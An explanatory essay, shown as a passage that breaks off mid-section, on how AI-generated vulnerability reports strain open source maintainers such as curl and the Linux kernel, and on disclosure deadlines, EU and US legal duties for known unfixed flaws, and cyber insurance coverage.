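If finders had to pay maintainers for each rejected report, those who check carefully would pay almost nothing and those who forward everything would pay a lot. Calabresi's rule supports this charge because finders can prevent false reports most cheaply. But maintainers would earn money by rejecting reports, so someone else would have to judge disputes. Even a small charge might also put off beginners, who occasionally send good reports.

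This charge would not pay for the patches. The better argument for making AI companies pay for them may be that the models they sell also help attackers. If a model raises the chance of a $500,000 breach through one flaw from 1% to 4%, it adds $15,000 of expected harm, whether or not its maker reports anything. A levy on sales of powerful models could fund repairs without penalizing companies for looking for flaws, because a company would owe the same amount however many it reported.

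The levy also has problems. The same models help defenders, so the net harm may be much smaller than $15,000 or even negative. Attackers can use free, downloadable models, whose makers would pay nothing under a levy on sales. A hospital that used a model to summarise records would pay the levy through higher prices, even though it had not made any attack more likely. The case for a levy depends mostly on how much AI has changed the chance of an attack on an unpatched flaw, and so far nobody has a good estimate of that.

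## What do the finders of flaws owe the people who must fix them?

A report of a flaw costs much less to send than to review. Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, gives an example in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The figures come from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of a company's 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each took $128,000 of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan, before anyone had fixed anything.

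A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the time spent reading the results. A stranger who scans an open source project pays only the $315 for the scan, and the project's maintainers have to read the results.

### curl and its bug bounty

Stenberg regularly publishes what curl receives and what the project does with it. He estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Companies that buy support contracts pay for a few people, including him, to work on curl full time.

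For years curl offered a bug bounty, a reward for each confirmed flaw. Bounties made sense when searching took skill and many hours, because the money drew people who would otherwise have done something else. By September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week, and each took several people hours to days to assess, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

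AI can make it profitable to submit bug bounty reports that are mostly false. Suppose a reward is $500 and a model can write a plausible report for $1. Submitting reports is then profitable if more than one in 500 is real, but the maintainers have to read them all to find the real ones. During 2025, curl received reports citing nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened. By Stenberg's count, fewer than one in twenty reports described a real vulnerability. curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026.

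The false reports did stop, but probably not because of the money. It is more likely that the AI models had improved. After curl reopened its reporting page in March, reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

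### Accurate reports in large numbers

Accurate reports take longer to handle than false ones, which an expert can often dismiss quickly. In his October slides, Stenberg said that each report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Most of the work is deciding whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. The team also has to identify which version introduced the flaw, write a public advisory, and discuss all of this with the finder (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026).

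The number of reports kept rising. On one day in May 2026 curl received 18, as many as in two months of 2024 (Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 May 2026). In the week before his letter of 24 October 2026, about ten arrived every day. If each took four hours, they would require 40 hours of work a day, or five people working full-time. The security team had seven members in 2025.

In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with support contracts (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports no known harm from the pause but adds that it was too early to be sure. The pause brought in no new paying customers, and he concludes that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected to get any patches in the next release anyway, which curl had moved to 2 September.

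The first batch from Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, shows how much work a mostly accurate report can still create. On 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
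| Wrong, and the suggested change would have created a flaw | 1 |

Garrity's earlier count of 19 rejections out of 34 presumably dates from before the team had finished. The confirmed share, 11%, is lower than curl's average for the year, partly because curl had begun to use a stricter definition of a vulnerability.

Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, so the scanner was good at finding bugs but poor at classifying them. Mislabelling an ordinary bug as a vulnerability creates extra work. Maintainers can fix an ordinary bug whenever they like, but a vulnerability needs a severity rating, a CVE number, an advisory and often a patch for older versions, and then everyone who runs curl has to react. Eleven of the 41 problems were still open on 18 November.

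### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has many more paid developers than curl, but its security team has a similar problem. *AI lovci na bagove zatrpali Linux bezbednosnu listu* (2026), a Serbian news report, describes how several researchers run the same AI tools and separately report the same findings. The team then spends its time forwarding messages to the right maintainers and explaining that somebody has already reported the problem.

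By late August the Linux kernel was approaching 2,000 CVE numbers per release, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). A release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so that is about 30 a day. The figure overstates the danger, because the kernel team gives a number to almost any fix that might affect security. But each number also means a patch that somebody downstream has to consider installing, because the team assigns numbers only after a fix exists.

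The load on maintainers may be easing. In November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, suggested that the flood of AI-prompted patches might have peaked (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked*, 2026). In one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes had begun to outnumber bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Maintainers still have to review those fixes.

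### What a deadline does

A finder can't make anybody write a patch. The finder's main leverage is the threat to publish the flaw, usually after 90 days. If the vendor misses that deadline, attackers learn of the flaw, customers complain, and the vendor suffers some of the harm it had been leaving to its users.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets how long a flaw stays secret and a vendor that then decides when to release the patch. Patching faster raises the vendor's costs but reduces users' losses. Because the vendor bears only part of those losses, it typically patches too late.

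To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that patching within *t* days costs the vendor $900,000 ÷ *t*. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, users lose $1,000 a day because some attackers find it independently. Once the flaw is public, users lose $9,000 a day until the patch arrives. The vendor bears a ninth of these losses through lost business.

| Patch released on | Cost of patching | Users' losses if the flaw stays secret | Total | Vendor's own cost |
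|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 | $61,667 |
| Day 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $33,333 |
| Day 90 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor patches on day 90, though day 30 would be best overall. Publishing the flaw on day 30 solves this, because each day of delay after publication costs the vendor $1,000, and from day 30 onwards waiting saves it less than that. A 90-day deadline would change nothing here. A 15-day deadline would backfire, because the vendor would still need until day 30 to patch at a reasonable cost, and the flaw would be public for 15 days before users had a patch. The total cost would then be $180,000.

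Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving a vendor more time doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the deadline should be shorter, though users who can't may be worse off.

Vendors seem to patch flaws sooner once they are public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Telang and two colleagues estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

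### FFmpeg's dispute with Google

The model fits a company better than a volunteer, as a public argument in 2025 showed. Volunteers do much of the work on FFmpeg, an open source program for converting and playing audio and video. Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts games. The maintainers fixed it but called the report "CVE slop". The New Stack's *FFmpeg to Google: Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs* (2025) describes their complaint that a very rich company was using AI to search hobbyists' code and leaving the hobbyists to fix what it found, with a 90-day deadline. They wanted patches or money along with the reports.

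Google had also begun to announce, within a week of reporting any flaw, which product the flaw affected and when the deadline would expire, but not the technical details. Google wanted to warn companies that build on the software that a patch was coming, but the announcement looks like more pressure to a volunteer.

The maintainers' argument about the flaw itself was weak, because an attacker can target anyone whose copy of FFmpeg will open a malicious file in the old format, whether or not that person plays old games. Their argument about the deadline was much stronger. In the model, if the party that must fix the flaw bears none of the users' losses, publication doesn't speed up the patch, and it raises those losses from $1,000 a day to $9,000.

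Real volunteers aren't that indifferent. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that no law obliges curl to fix flaws, but that ignoring them would betray its users and damage its reputation. Some curl developers also have contracts that require secure releases. So the deadline does push maintainers like him to act, but mostly through their conscience. In May he wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his hours.

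### Do fixed deadlines suit large volumes?

The model has one flaw and one vendor. When there are many flaws, a vendor's capacity to patch them matters more than its willingness. Suppose a project can patch 20 flaws in 90 days, and a finder reports 60 on the same day with a 90-day deadline. At the deadline, 40 flaws become public without a patch. If the finder instead reports 20 each quarter, every flaw can stay secret until it is patched, and the last patch still comes out after 270 days. A finder who reports in bulk should therefore set deadlines according to how many reports are already waiting.

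Large projects have instead started to drop secrecy for most flaws. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked finders to report flaws of low or medium severity in public and has kept only high and critical ones private. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions have quickly turned out to be below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. Outsiders can also spot an incomplete fix before the release. He accepts that attackers get slightly more time to use the minor flaws. He had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but somebody else could then have assigned them CVE numbers through the CVE programme's appeals process.

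*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes Linux kernel rules under which bugs found with AI now go through the public process without an embargo. The reasoning is that others are finding the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, calls for governments, vendors and infrastructure operators to run disclosure as a joint national and international effort, according to an abstract of her article that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. Such an effort could help deployers cope with many patches at once. It would do less for a maintainer who gets ten reports a day, unless it included people to read them.

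### What finders can do before they report

Besides reproducing a flaw and removing duplicates, finders can explain the flaw briefly and check it against the project's threat model, a document that lists the attacks the software is meant to withstand. CNCF advises maintainers to publish a threat model and finders to feed it to their scanners. A project that has never written one has little reason to complain when a scanner misjudges what the software is meant to withstand.

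In their pilot, GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw findings down to the 99 checked reports that Wolf and Cochran describe, about 16 for each of the six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. Checking the rest at half an hour each would have taken the six projects more than 900 hours.

A tested fix saves the recipient further work. The security company Trail of Bits reports bugs in 70 open source codebases and proposes fixes for some. Its running tally, *Issues found*, lists 2,036 potential bugs. Projects have accepted 466 fixes, and another 213 are waiting for a decision. Maintainers have accepted about two-thirds of the proposed fixes, but two-thirds of the reports have no fix listed. The firm may also have fixed the easier bugs first.

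Sending a fix with a report saves curl's maintainers only part of the work, because most of their time goes into assessment. Some of the patches from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Stenberg has had a better experience with Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools. Its searches have led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, and its employees have written several dozen changes to the code (Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*). Aisle also sent 160 ordinary bugs, many with patches, and said that they weren't vulnerabilities. The maintainers fix these in whatever order they like, with no deadline (Stenberg's weekly letter of 25 September 2026). Anthropic's scanner had labelled 36 bugs of this kind as vulnerabilities.

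Anthropic's outside reviewers and its practice of slowing down on request also spare the maintainers, but the flaws then wait at Anthropic instead.

### The case against holding findings back

Users can't protect themselves from a flaw that its finder keeps private. How much this matters depends on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that chance in 2017 at 20% a year, which works out to about 5% during a 90-day embargo. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to 90%, the chance during the embargo would be about 43%, and secrecy would protect far fewer users.

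Evidence is mixed on how often separate finders now find the same flaws. The duplicates on the kernel's security list suggest that people with similar tools find similar flaws, and Stenberg thinks others would probably have found the 45 problems that Anthropic's scanner reported. But different tools can find different flaws. Stenberg wrote on 24 August 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing left to report in curl. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle's own system then found six flaws that received CVE numbers. Fort's company sells that system, but Stenberg is the source for the earlier empty results.

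Severity seems the best guide to when a finder should report a flaw. Holding back a hundred minor flaws until the maintainers have time does users little harm. A serious flaw should go to the maintainers at once, however long their queue, and maintainers do make time for one. In October, curl released a version a few weeks early because of one high-severity report, its first since 2023 (Stenberg 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

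Secrecy can also fail before a patch is ready, as it did that month with PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP and reported two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that word leaked early and the project shipped emergency fixes on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers with AI tools would work out the flaws before websites could install the patch. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

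The mass attacks had not come by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. CISA counts attacks on decoys as exploitation, so its urgent deadline for PHP is consistent with the absence of mass attacks. The fast patches and the restricted sites may have prevented something worse, or the flaws may have been harder to use at scale than people feared. Either way, the leak left website owners with a hurried week of patching and lost visits, and PHP's developers had to make an emergency release.

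## Who is legally responsible for a flaw that was known and not fixed?

Vendors have always shipped software with flaws, but they usually didn't know which ones. A company that scans its own code with AI gets a written list of them. If it ships the product with some of those flaws unfixed, its legal responsibility depends on where it sells, when the product reached the market, and whether the flaws have harmed anyone.

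### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers software and connected devices that a business supplies in the EU, even free of charge. The company that markets the product under its own name counts as the manufacturer and has most of the duties.

Since 11 September 2026, the act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are using. Its duties to build secure products and repair flaws start on 11 December 2027. Sistany gave the same dates in September 2026, so the EU had not moved them by then.

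A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell the affected users.

The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market. The repair duties apply to those products only if the manufacturer substantially changes them after the duties begin. A company may therefore have to report an attack on a router it sold in 2019 without having to repair the router under this act.

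From December 2027, a manufacturer must:

- sell only products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities"
- remediate flaws "without delay", in relation to the risk
- provide security updates free of charge, normally for at least five years
- test the product regularly and keep a list of its components

Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

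The act defines an exploitable flaw as one that an attacker could use effectively under practical conditions. AI can change which flaws meet that definition even if the code stays the same. Anyone with a good model may now be able to use a flaw that only a few experts could have used in 2024. Sistany sees the same problem in Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Its evaluators can certify a product with known flaws if only a very capable attacker could use them, and nobody reopens the certificate when such attacks become easier.

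The act is more lenient about old versions. A manufacturer may repair only the newest version if users can move to it free of charge and without other costs, which spares the manufacturer much of the backporting. If the new version needs a faster computer, though, the manufacturer has to keep repairing the old one.

### Flaws in open source components

A manufacturer that builds a free library into its product is responsible for the library's flaws in that product. When the manufacturer finds a flaw, it must report it to the maintainer and remediate it without waiting for volunteers to do so. If it has written a patch, it must share the code.

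This puts much of the cost on vendors, but maintainers still have to triage the reports. If 50 manufacturers scan the same library, its maintainers may receive 50 reports of one flaw and several different patches.

The maintainers don't have to answer those manufacturers, because the act places no duties on people who share code outside any commercial activity. But according to the act's preamble, charging more for technical support than it costs to provide can be a sign of commercial activity, so a developer who earns a living from support contracts may need legal advice.

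Lighter rules apply to "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software it helps develop. The authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Regulators enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, while the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation themselves. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to Jones Day's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the directive now covers software and that manufacturers are liable for defective products regardless of fault.

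A missing security update can make a product defective if supplying the update was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer can't escape liability by pointing out that a criminal carried out the attack, or by excluding liability in its licence. But if the victim ignored an available update, a court may reduce the compensation.

The directive protects only individuals, who can claim for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. They can't claim for purely financial losses or a breach of privacy alone. So if attackers empty a customer's bank account through a flaw in an app, the customer has to claim under another law.

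Volunteers are not liable under the directive either, because it excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in that software.

According to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, claimants can also get access to the company's evidence and use presumptions that the product was defective or caused the damage, which the company can try to disprove. If a company refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes a defect. A claimant's lawyer would ask early on for any list of unfixed flaws from an AI scan.

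National governments have been slow to put the directive into law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that about a third of them had published draft laws. By about September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so in full, and twelve others, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

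In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a company under the directive, because directives bind governments. Courts there must interpret existing national rules in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state. The same flaw could therefore have different legal consequences in Hungary and France for a while.

### The United States

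No general US law requires a vendor to repair a known flaw, and licence terms usually prevent customers from recovering much. In the 1990s a bug in a Timberline Software program made a bid by the construction company Mortenson $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had given a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a licence clause that limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software.

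Courts often refuse to apply contract clauses that limit a vendor's liability to gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. Delta Air Lines is relying on this in its case against CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Delta puts its losses at $500 million, and a Georgia judge allowed the gross negligence claim to proceed in May 2025. A record showing that a vendor knew about a serious flaw and shipped the software anyway could help a customer argue gross negligence.

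Ordinary negligence is harder to use. A court might well find that leaving a flaw unfixed was unreasonable under Hand's formula, but most harm from software flaws is financial, and many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Regulators have had more success. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a consumer protection case against the router maker ASUS. The FTC alleged that ASUS had advertised its routers as secure, often failed to fix flaws promptly, and didn't tell customers about the risks. Attackers had gained access to the storage devices of more than 12,900 customers. The settlement required independent audits of ASUS's security programme for 20 years.

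The best-known case over an uninstalled patch was against a company that used the software, the credit bureau Equifax. It failed to install a patch that had been available since March 2017, and attackers took the data of about 147 million people. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. It paid a further $149 million to shareholders who had lost money when the share price fell.

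Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can sue when a company misleads investors about its security. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023, after Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The SEC's evidence included an internal form from September 2020 in which staff had written that security issues were turning up faster than engineers could resolve them. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Shareholders had already settled their own suit for $26 million.

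Many vendors are probably now in the situation the SolarWinds form describes. The backlog alone didn't break securities law, but the judge let the claims over the company's public description of its security go forward. A vendor with a long list of unfixed flaws should therefore be careful about how it describes its security on its website.

Vendors that sell to the government face a stricter rule. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from suppliers that knowingly charge it for something other than what they promised. In 2008 James Glenn, who worked for a Cisco distributor, told Cisco about serious flaws in its video surveillance software. Cisco kept selling the software for years, and in 2019 it paid $8.6 million to settle the resulting case, although there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Glenn received part of the money.

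In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would make vendors liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, with protection for those that followed good practice. Congress never passed such a law. The Trump administration has moved away from that approach. In June 2025 it issued an order dropping a plan to make federal suppliers submit proof of secure development for checking, and in January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring agencies to collect suppliers' signed assurances. The stricter federal rules on known flaws apply to agencies and the cloud services they use.

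### CISA's directive for federal agencies

The four factors in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which are exposure, known attacks, automation and control, are yes-or-no questions with 16 possible combinations of answers. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), from a company that sells tools for finding flaws, sorts them into five classes:

| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Attackers already use the flaw and it gives them total control |
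| 3 days | No known attacks, but the system is publicly exposed, and an automated attack would give total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws that attackers already use |
| 60 days | A system that isn't exposed, with a flaw that allows automated attacks but only partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

CISA tested the sorting on one large agency before issuing the directive. Only 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day class, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, CyberScoop reports. A flaw can also move between classes, because taking a system off the internet can lengthen the deadline and a newly reported attack can shorten it.

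The last class has no deadline. Sistany points out that this makes some long-term backlog official government policy. He thinks CISA was right, because agencies would ignore an order to patch everything promptly.

The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines, including the three-day limit, aggressive and almost unrealistic, and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. It also warns that people may treat the deadlines as a standard for every organisation. A US court could conceivably treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although CISA wrote them only for agencies.

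An agency's deadline runs from when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws or when the agency finds the flaw on one of its systems and records it on a federal dashboard, whichever comes first. The agency's own discovery can therefore create a deadline before anyone has attacked.

Agencies whose scanning tools don't report to the dashboard automatically must report by hand every two weeks. CISA made reporting compulsory before it set these deadlines for it.

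The directive covers only publicly disclosed flaws. CISA answers three of the four questions for each CVE number, so a flaw known only from a vendor's private records has no class or deadline.

### Does any duty on vendors start from private knowledge?

Sistany claims that "no regulatory instrument reaching vendors triggers on internal knowledge". In his account, the rules apply only after somebody else has used the flaw, because regulators can see an attack but not what a vendor's engineers knew. A vendor that finds a flaw, rates its severity and postpones the fix can therefore keep it secret for as long as nobody else uses it.

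Sistany is right that the reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act starts only with an attack. He is less convincing about the repair duties that begin in 2027. He describes them as process duties, meaning that a vendor must have a procedure for handling flaws but doesn't have to fix any particular one before a release. But the ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws applies to the product, not the procedure. A manufacturer that knows or has reason to believe that its product breaks the rules must also correct, withdraw or recall it immediately. The duty to fix a flaw in an open source component starts when the manufacturer identifies the flaw.

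The claim is also wrong for some vendors that serve the US government. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for agency use, is making new rules compulsory from 7 December 2026. *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (FedRAMP, 2026) requires providers to search for flaws continuously and to track, respond to and report every one they detect. At the strictest level, FedRAMP expects a provider to reduce the risk from the most dangerous kind of flaw within 12 hours of evaluating it. Providers that don't follow the rules will lose their certification after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026).

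| Rule | What triggers it | Does private knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | An attack that the manufacturer learns about | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, repair from December 2027 | A known flaw in the product | Yes |
| Product Liability Directive | Harm to a person | Only as evidence |
| FTC cases | Unreasonable or misleading security practices | Often, as evidence |
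| False Claims Act | Knowingly misleading the government | Yes |
| FedRAMP | A flaw that the cloud provider detects | Yes |

The general claim is too strong, but the practical problem behind it remains. An EU authority can demand a manufacturer's records, but the manufacturer writes them. FedRAMP providers likewise evaluate their own flaws. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires them to tell agencies about flaws, including ones they have decided to accept, so outsiders can see some of the backlog but not flaws the provider never recorded.

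Sistany also discusses a compliance specialist's objection that vendors have good reason to fix their private findings early, since an attack would start the 24-hour clock. Sistany accepts this but answers that the incentive affects only the order in which engineers fix flaws and doesn't give them more hours. The incentive also favours shallow flaws that outsiders are likely to find over deep ones.

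### A duty that rewards not looking

If a vendor's duty starts only when it knows about a flaw, the vendor has a reason not to look, as finders do. In the earlier example, a $10,000 fix prevents $20,000 of expected losses, and we can assume the scan costs almost nothing.

| Rule | Scan and fix | Scan and leave the flaw | Don't scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays only for flaws it knew about | $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
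| Vendor pays whether it knew or not | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Under the first rule, the vendor does best by not scanning, and its customers bear the $20,000. Under the second, it does best to scan and fix what it finds. The Product Liability Directive is close to the second rule, so it gives vendors a reason to scan, but only for the kinds of harm it covers. It gives no such reason to a vendor whose customers are all businesses.

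A law can also require vendors to look for flaws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires "effective and regular tests", and FedRAMP sets how often providers should scan. Courts can have a similar effect by considering what a vendor should have known. Ignorance is harder to excuse now that AI has made scans cheap. But reading the results can cost hundreds of times as much as the scan, so a small company could still reasonably argue that it couldn't afford to look everywhere.

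Sistany suggests four ways to create an independent record of a vendor's findings, which would have to reach a third party without the vendor being able to edit it:

- an auditor with access to the vendor's systems
- a certificate that the vendor keeps only if it continues to share its findings
- a sealed statement that somebody else holds
- a term in the customer's contract

He thinks contracts are the fastest route because a buyer can ask for the figures today. CISA has already told agencies to review their contracts for changes that the directive requires.

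He also predicts that if a government bases duties on what vendors privately know, and there is no independent record, vendors will find fewer flaws. If the number holds steady, his argument is wrong. The EU's repair duties may test this from December 2027, but a fall would be hard to measure because nobody publishes how many flaws vendors find now.

An independent record would carry a serious risk, because a list of confirmed, unfixed flaws in shipped products is extremely useful to attackers. Sistany himself thinks it may be the most sensitive document an engineering organisation holds, and a collection of such lists from hundreds of vendors would be an even better target. The third party could instead hold cryptographic fingerprints, like those Anthropic publishes for its findings. These wouldn't prove that the vendor had recorded everything unless the scanning tool created them automatically,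 just as the agencies' tools automatically report to the federal dashboard.

Record-keeping alone doesn't get flaws fixed. Under the directive that BOD 26-04 replaced, agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that they faced no penalty for missing deadlines.

US law already produces some outside evidence of what vendors know. The FTC required audits of ASUS, but only after the company had got into trouble. Rewards like the one Glenn received in the Cisco case also give employees a reason to keep a copy of a vendor's list of known flaws, since they can earn a share of a settlement.

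### 500 flaws found, 200 left in the product

Suppose a company sells a backup program for home computers in Europe and the US, and runs an online version for a US federal agency. Its AI scan finds 500 real flaws, and the company fixes 300 before the next release. Its engineers think attackers couldn't use 140 of the other 200 in practice. Of the 60 that attackers could use, 40 are in the company's own code and 20 are in an open source library.

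| Law | Release in January 2027 | Release in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report a flaw only if attackers use it | Fix the 60 exploitable flaws before selling; handle the other 140 according to risk |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people whom a defect harms | The same |
| US contract and negligence law | No general duty to fix | The same, unless the law changes |
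| FTC and securities law | Don't mislead customers or investors about security | The same |
| False Claims Act | Don't knowingly mislead the agency | The same |
| FedRAMP, for the online version | Track, respond to and report every flaw in the service | The same |
| CISA's directive | The agency has deadlines; the company has them only if its contract requires it | The same |

If the company releases the program in January 2027, it can legally sell the program in the EU with all 200 flaws. It doesn't have to tell the library's volunteers about the 20 in the library. The repair duties that start in December 2027 won't apply to this version unless the company changes it substantially, so vendors have a reason to release products before then.

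Suppose attackers use one of the 40 flaws in March 2027 to erase customers' family photos. The company must send its warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, and it must also tell the affected users. It doesn't have to mention the other 199 flaws. A customer in Hungary can claim compensation without proving carelessness. In Texas, the licence will probably limit a customer's claim to the price of the program, unless a court decides that shipping with that flaw was gross negligence. The scan report would be the main evidence of negligence.

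Business customers are in a weaker position than the Hungarian family. A design studio that loses its clients' photos can't use the directive, so its claim depends on its contract with the company and on national negligence law.

To release the program in January 2028, the company must first deal with the 60 exploitable flaws, which costs $600,000 at $10,000 each. It could probably sell the program sooner by switching off a vulnerable feature, because a flaw that nobody can reach isn't exploitable in practice. It would still have to handle the remaining flaws according to their risk. It must also report the 20 library flaws to the maintainers and share any patches it writes. If a new AI model later makes some of the 140 flaws exploitable, the company must fix those too for as long as it supports the product.

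A competitor whose program had the same 60 flaws but had never been scanned would have no known flaws to fix. It could start selling the program at once and would be $600,000 better off. Whether that is legal depends on whether an EU authority decides that "effective and regular tests" now include an AI scan.

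## Does cyber insurance pay for fixing flaws or only for the damage?

Cyber insurance pays mainly for damage. If attackers used one of the backup company's 200 unfixed flaws, its insurer might pay for investigators, lost income and customers' claims. The insurer would not normally pay to fix the flaw before an attack, and often won't pay to fix it afterwards.

### What a policy pays for

Policy documents from Coalition (2026), which designs and sells cyber insurance, show what a small customer gets. Barton-upon-Humber Town Council, in England, paid £198.24 for a year's cover from June 2025, up to a limit of £250,000. Allianz and two other insurers carry the risk. After an attack they would pay, usually less the first £1,000, for:

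- investigators, and help with informing the people affected
- ransom payments
- income lost while computers are down, normally after the first eight hours
- restoring data and software
- legal costs and compensation if others sue, and some regulators' fines

Restoring means bringing data and software back to "the level or condition at which they existed" before the attack. The insurers exclude the cost to "identify, remove, or remediate computer program errors or vulnerabilities". A 2026 policy for lawyers in Oregon, PLF's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement*, excludes the same work in nearly the same words. Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019) excludes "repair, upgrade, correction" costs, with an exception for recovering data. The insurance industry calls improvements to the old system "betterment". Insurers usually pay for only part of it or none, according to the Canadian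 law firm BLG (2022).

The exclusion makes sense for routine patching. Insurance spreads the cost of events that hit a few customers unpredictably, but every customer has to install patches all the time. An insurer that paid for patching would have to raise premiums by the full cost of the work plus its own expenses.

It makes less sense after an attack, because restoring an old program also restores its flaw. When a repair would shorten an interruption, the insurers under Coalition's policy pay for a more secure version if it costs at most 25% more than repairing the old one. If the repair would cost $40,000, they would pay up to $50,000 for the replacement. They also pay consultants to find and fix the failure, if this costs no more than the lost income it prevents. The council's policy allows £40 for outside help before any claim.

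Policies also differ on outages that no attacker caused, like those in November. Coalition's policy covers income lost through a "systems failure", which probably includes a patch that goes wrong. The Oregon policy covers only interruptions that follow a security breach, so a firm that broke its own system by rushing to install a patch would bear the loss.

### Clauses on flaws that stay open

Some insurers pay less, or nothing, if attackers used a flaw that the customer had time to patch. Allens' *Monitoring your systems and addressing vulnerabilities* (2023) describes the usual conditions: the flaw has a CVE number, a patch exists, and the customer has done nothing for a set time, commonly 30 days.

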